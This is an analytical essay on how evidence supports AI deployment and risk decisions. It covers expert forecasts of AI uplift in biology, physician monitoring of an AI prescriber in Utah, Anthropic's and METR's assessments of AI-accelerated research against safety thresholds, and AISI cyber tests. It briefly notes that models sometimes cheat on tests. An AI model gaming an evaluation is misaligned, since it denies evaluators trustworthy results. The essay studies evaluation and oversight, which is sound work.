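Most of the virologists' error also came from overestimating beginners. They overestimated the success rate with AI by about 35 percentage points, but they also overestimated the rate without AI by 23. Someone who has done laboratory work for years may have forgotten how hard it is at first. The virologists may have been no worse than the superforecasters at predicting how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double the success rate.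 The estimate from all five tasks was 1.4 times, with a range that includes both groups' figures.

The trial's designers were also too optimistic. They used expert advice and pilot tests to plan for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### How the result changed estimates of risk

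Parry and colleagues also asked respondents for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

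The change was modest, given that the result surprised most of them. One reason may be that they were thinking about 2028, while the trial had tested models from 2025. Another may be that hardly anyone's estimate of outbreak risk depends only on beginners. When respondents imagined a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk rose only to 0.7%.

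The respondents' estimates also moved closer together, although people with different views on AI risk often fail to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did little to change each other's views in four months of discussion. A measurement may have been more persuasive than discussion, but Parry and colleagues had also shown respondents each other's forecasts, which alone could have brought their estimates together.

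Nobody will be able to check these estimates of risk directly for a very long time. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an outbreak favors the first expert by a ratio of only:

0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012

The evidence would favor the lower estimate by three to one only after about 91 such years in a row. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust.

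### Are experts wrong in opposite directions?

The two biology studies suggest that experts underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its real-world effects. Experts could be making both mistakes because they judge AI as they would a person. If most virologists fail a virology test, experts may expect AI to fail it for years. Once AI passes, they may expect it to help a beginner as much as a virologist with the same score would. The order of events fits this explanation, because the predictions about the trial came after o3's result on the test.

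There is good evidence that experts underestimate AI's scores. They did so in Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament, the virology study and the institute's late-2025 survey. The evidence that experts overestimate how much AI helps people comes mostly from two trials of models from 2025, Active Site's trial and METR's 2025 trial of software developers. In METR's trial, outside experts expected AI to save time, and it didn't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, so this kind of error may have little to do with AI.

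A survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 points the other way. Most of them had professional or academic experience in AI, and as a group they expected much faster progress than most people do. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened by the end of the year:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 88% | 80.9% |
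| OSWorld score (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench score (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted scores that were too low on some tests and too high on another, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure that the survey had given them. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she called the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

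Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much better they work with it, so this survey doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. It does show that "real-world effects" is too broad a category, because forecasters can underestimate how many people will buy a product and still overestimate how much it helps a beginner with a difficult physical task. The same respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high" under its safety policy that year. OpenAI did raise it, but the rating was the company's judgment about its models, so it doesn't measure harm either.

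Effects that depend on other people's decisions may also lag behind ability by an unpredictable amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster says driverless-car technology develops faster than it is put to use, because companies have to deal with new regulations in each city. Someone who forecasts only the technology would expect the cars too soon.

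A better test of the pattern would be to ask the same people to predict both a new model's score on the virology test and its effect in a laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues already have forecasts for repeats of Active Site's trial. The median respondent expects 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. But each trial would need about 800 people with AI, roughly ten times as many as the original had, to have an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, although much of that went into setting it up. It would be cheaper to compare how far people get through the individual steps, because success is more common there and a difference is easier to detect. The researchers would then have to show that people who get further are also more likely to finish.

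## What evidence deployment and risk decisions have rested on

People usually have to decide whether to use an AI system, or whether to treat it as dangerous, before the evidence is complete. In 2026, Utah let an AI prescribe medicine while a physician checked what it had done. Anthropic relied much more on opinion that year when it had to judge whether its models might be able to speed up AI research dangerously.

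### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

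A clean record, like that of the 100 conversations in the study of Google's chatbot AMIE, doesn't rule out occasional errors. After n patients without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n.

| Stage | When the physician sees the decision | Highest plausible error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 to 100 | Before the patient gets the prescription | About 3% |
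| Patients 101 to 500 | Afterwards | About 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| Later patients | Afterwards, for a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The first stage protects patients best because the physician can stop a wrong prescription, but it can't detect rare errors. The second stage can detect rarer errors, though some may reach patients before anyone notices. Both limits assume that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only 80%, finding no errors in 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.7%.

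The weekly sample is mainly useful for noticing that the system has got worse. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and a software update raises the error rate to 2%. The chance that the physician's sample contains an error in the first week is 33%. The chance of having found at least one error passes 95% after eight weeks, and by then about 160 patients have had a wrong prescription. If the physician checked 100 patients a week, it would pass 95% in two weeks.

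Requiring zero errors would also be a mistake. A system that errs with one patient in 100 has a 63% chance of making at least one error in the first stage, and doctors may err just as often. To judge whether the AI is good enough, Utah would need to know how often doctors make mistakes with similar patients.

The physician's reviews are expert recognition, and they aren't blinded. A physician who sees a plausible prescription may approve it without considering what they would have chosen. The reviews also can't show whether the patient's skin improved, but contacting a sample of patients a few months later could.

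The evidence may still be adequate for this decision. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so it can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. Most of its errors should therefore do little harm. The same three stages would be much too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000, because in a group of 500 patients, more likely than not, none would die.

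### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. One concern is that AI could take over AI research and improve so quickly that safety work can't keep up. In a February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model couldn't yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

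Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so they no longer showed what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

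Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had first answered differently, but Anthropic contacted them before reporting this and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

That wasn't quite accurate. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR objected in its original review, published in May 2026, that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as negative. The other 15 had put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up.

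### Why METR accepted the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Its most serious objection was that someone who thought there was a 1% chance and someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same survey answer, "below 50%". The cutoff for adding safeguards can be far lower than that. It was 5% for the developer in the earlier example, so this answer wouldn't show whether a person's estimate was above or below the cutoff.

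METR also doubted that staff could judge how AI affected their work, because developers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own speed. It was especially skeptical of guesses about how useful a model could be at most when they came from people who had barely used it.

The wording may have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was a main input for deciding whether the model required a higher safety level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months."

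The follow-up could have added to this, because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied more risk. If a fifth of all 16 had misunderstood the question, contacting those five would correct about one mistake and leave about two among the other 11. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

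It also called the small sample a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 15 people with clear answers at random, and all of them sincerely doubted the model, up to about 18% of its staff could have thought otherwise. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure what employees believe, and they could all be wrong.

Two of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. First, a model could greatly speed up AI progress without completely replacing any researcher, if it ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people chose the direction of research. Second, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, for example a comparison of how well AI does in each field.

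METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research autonomously in key fields, and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating such a field. Months of public use are good evidence because many people try a model in ways its developer didn't think of, but this evidence doesn't exist yet when a developer decides whether to release a model.

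### Better questions for staff

METR proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting respondents give any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each had used the model. It recommended tracking figures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use computing power and how much the company spends on research.

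*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, suggests instead that surveys about AI's effect on research should favor employees who understand exactly what each measure of uplift means and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are unrepresentative. This makes sense if the aim is to get a good estimate rather than to record staff opinion. However, people who have thought a lot about AI forecasting may share the same assumptions, and a company could choose respondents who are likely to give the answer it wants. The company could also survey a representative sample of staff and publish the two sets of results separately.

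### Tests that couldn't set an upper limit

Harder tests might have reduced the need for opinion. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, before its release. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks, some involving research, hoping to quickly find the limit of what the model could do.

Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's tests. METR didn't find a limit to the model's capabilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

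METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on how the model worked. On difficult tasks the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. The scores also fitted the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for the same conclusion. METR said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the company.

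Finding hard enough tests has remained a problem. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing, so the company no longer considers only whether a model could replace a person. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

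In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the code in the company's products and systems. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests were saturated, according to a blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company conceded several objections to its reasoning without changing its conclusions.

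Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

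Both descriptions are correct if the estimate is 1.97. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3 and not realize how close the company was to its own threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

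### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based that view on a much larger investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic. They studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, but they didn't try the unreleased models.

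The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
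| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method matters at least as much, because most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, and some of them imply almost no acceleration. An ordinary pace after October 2025 would also look fast if Anthropic's models had improved unusually slowly before then. If the earlier pace had been a quarter higher, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

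Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding the recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that its most capable model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. But even if staff were right, progress as a whole could be only twice as fast. If a share f of the research process becomes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the overall speedup is:

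1 / (1 − f + f/12)

This equals 2 when f is about 0.55. A researcher might set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of several days but still wait as long as before for the training run to finish.

### Evidence that the public can't see

METR's overall judgment rested on more than these scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what information it hid, and told readers they had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

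For anyone outside the two organizations, much of this assessment is therefore expert recognition, even though the experts were looking at measurements. There are reasons to take it seriously. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz also says METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so its conclusion doesn't simply repeat its earlier belief.

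There are also reasons for caution. METR needs the goodwill of AI companies to carry out this kind of investigation, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Team members also disagreed about the result.

Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report. An easier check would be for Anthropic to show the same evidence to a second evaluator, who would write down an estimate before learning METR's. If the two estimates were close, outsiders would at least know that the result didn't depend on who had read the evidence.

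### Whether AI caused the speedup

The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure.

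Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He is concerned with the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. One model he uses for the pace of software progress is:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI. If AI doubles labor and nothing else changes, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But a company whose researchers have twice as many ideas to test has good reason to buy twice as much computing power, and with both doubled, progress is twice as fast. Whether AI caused all of that increase depends partly on how it is counted, since the company might not have bought the extra computing power without AI. The answer matters more to someone designing regulation, because if Tadepalli is right, limiting the computing power available for research would slow progress a good deal,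 even if AI kept getting better at writing code.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a more basic challenge. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance for that, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

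This explanation fits the public scores well, and the unreleased models, which suggest that Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, don't rule it out, because OpenAI's lasted too. METR may have seen evidence that separates the two explanations, such as internal measures of what AI contributes to each stage of research. If so, it couldn't publish that evidence, and readers have to decide how far to trust its estimate of 80%.

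### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. A few days earlier, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, had already concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed it.

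A day before the announcement, the company wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." As Zinner says, both statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on expectations is sensible here because a measured rate of progress is always out of date. Suppose the pace rises steadily over a year to three times its old level. The average for the year is twice the old pace, so by the time a company has measured a doubling, its current pace has already tripled.

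But outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a measurement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want investors to hear that its research is speeding up, but it might equally want to avoid the extra obligations that come with crossing a threshold, so outsiders can't infer from its motives which way the claim might be wrong. It would help if the company published its forecasts for the next models, perhaps after a delay, so that people could see whether they come true.

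On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases keeps new models from the public but doesn't by itself slow research inside the company, which this threshold concerns.

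### A cyber test that the models passed

Developers can assess a model's risk much more easily when it does the dangerous thing in a test. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help, in every run they completed. AISI said this supported the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had given both models under its safety policy.

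The result establishes that the models can carry out a long and difficult attack under the test's conditions, whatever any expert had previously thought of them. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company.

A success can also be misleading, since models sometimes cheat, but people can check it by reading the record of what the model did, looking for shortcuts and running the test again. A failure is harder to check, because they would have to think of every other way someone might have got the model to succeed, such as giving it better instructions, more time or a missing tool.

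### Why failures rule out so little

We can put rough numbers on this difference. Take the same developer, who started with a 20% chance that a model had a dangerous ability, or odds of 0.25. If the model has the ability, it succeeds in a share r of attempts. But there is a probability h that something about the test, such as a missing tool, would make even a capable model fail every time. After k failures, the odds are:

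0.25 × [h + (1 − h)(1 − r)ᵏ]

If r is 20% and h is 30%, ten failures reduce the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to about 9%, and 50 failures reduce it to 7%. Further failures make hardly any difference, because the part that depends on h doesn't shrink however often the developer repeats the same test, so the probability stays above the developer's 5% cutoff. A single genuine success would raise it to 100%.

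To get below 5%, the developer has to reduce h by trying harder to make the model succeed. It could give the model better tools and more computing time, or have specialists coach it. If this reduced h to 5%, a long run of failures would bring the probability down to about 1%. These extra efforts cost more than repeating the test, and people can reasonably disagree about how small h is.

Failure on an easier task can be much stronger evidence. A model that can't write a working 50-line program almost certainly can't run a research project, because any model that could run the project could also write the program. So simple tests of autonomous work can rule out dangerous abilities as long as models fail them. Once a model such as Opus 4.6 passes nearly all of them, this argument no longer works, and the developer needs harder tests or another kind of evidence.

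Results of this kind also go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke into the network that its two successors got through every time. AISI could fairly have said that GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no sign of the ability, but this finding would have been a poor guide to the next model.

Experts' doubts have the same weakness as failed tests, and asking more experts may not fix it. Suppose an employee is 0.7 times as likely to doubt that the model has the ability if it does as if it doesn't. If 16 employees doubted it independently, their doubts would multiply the odds that the model has the ability by 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.003, lowering the probability from 20% to less than 0.1%. But if all 16 had used the model for the same kind of work with the same in-house tools, they might have missed the same things. In the extreme case, all 16 doubts would count as one, and the probability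 would fall only to about 15%.

Anthropic could have learned more by giving a few of those employees two weeks to try to get Opus 4.6 to do an entry-level researcher's job. Success would have largely settled whether the model could do it. If they had failed, they could have based their doubts on a serious attempt and reported what they tried and where the model went wrong.
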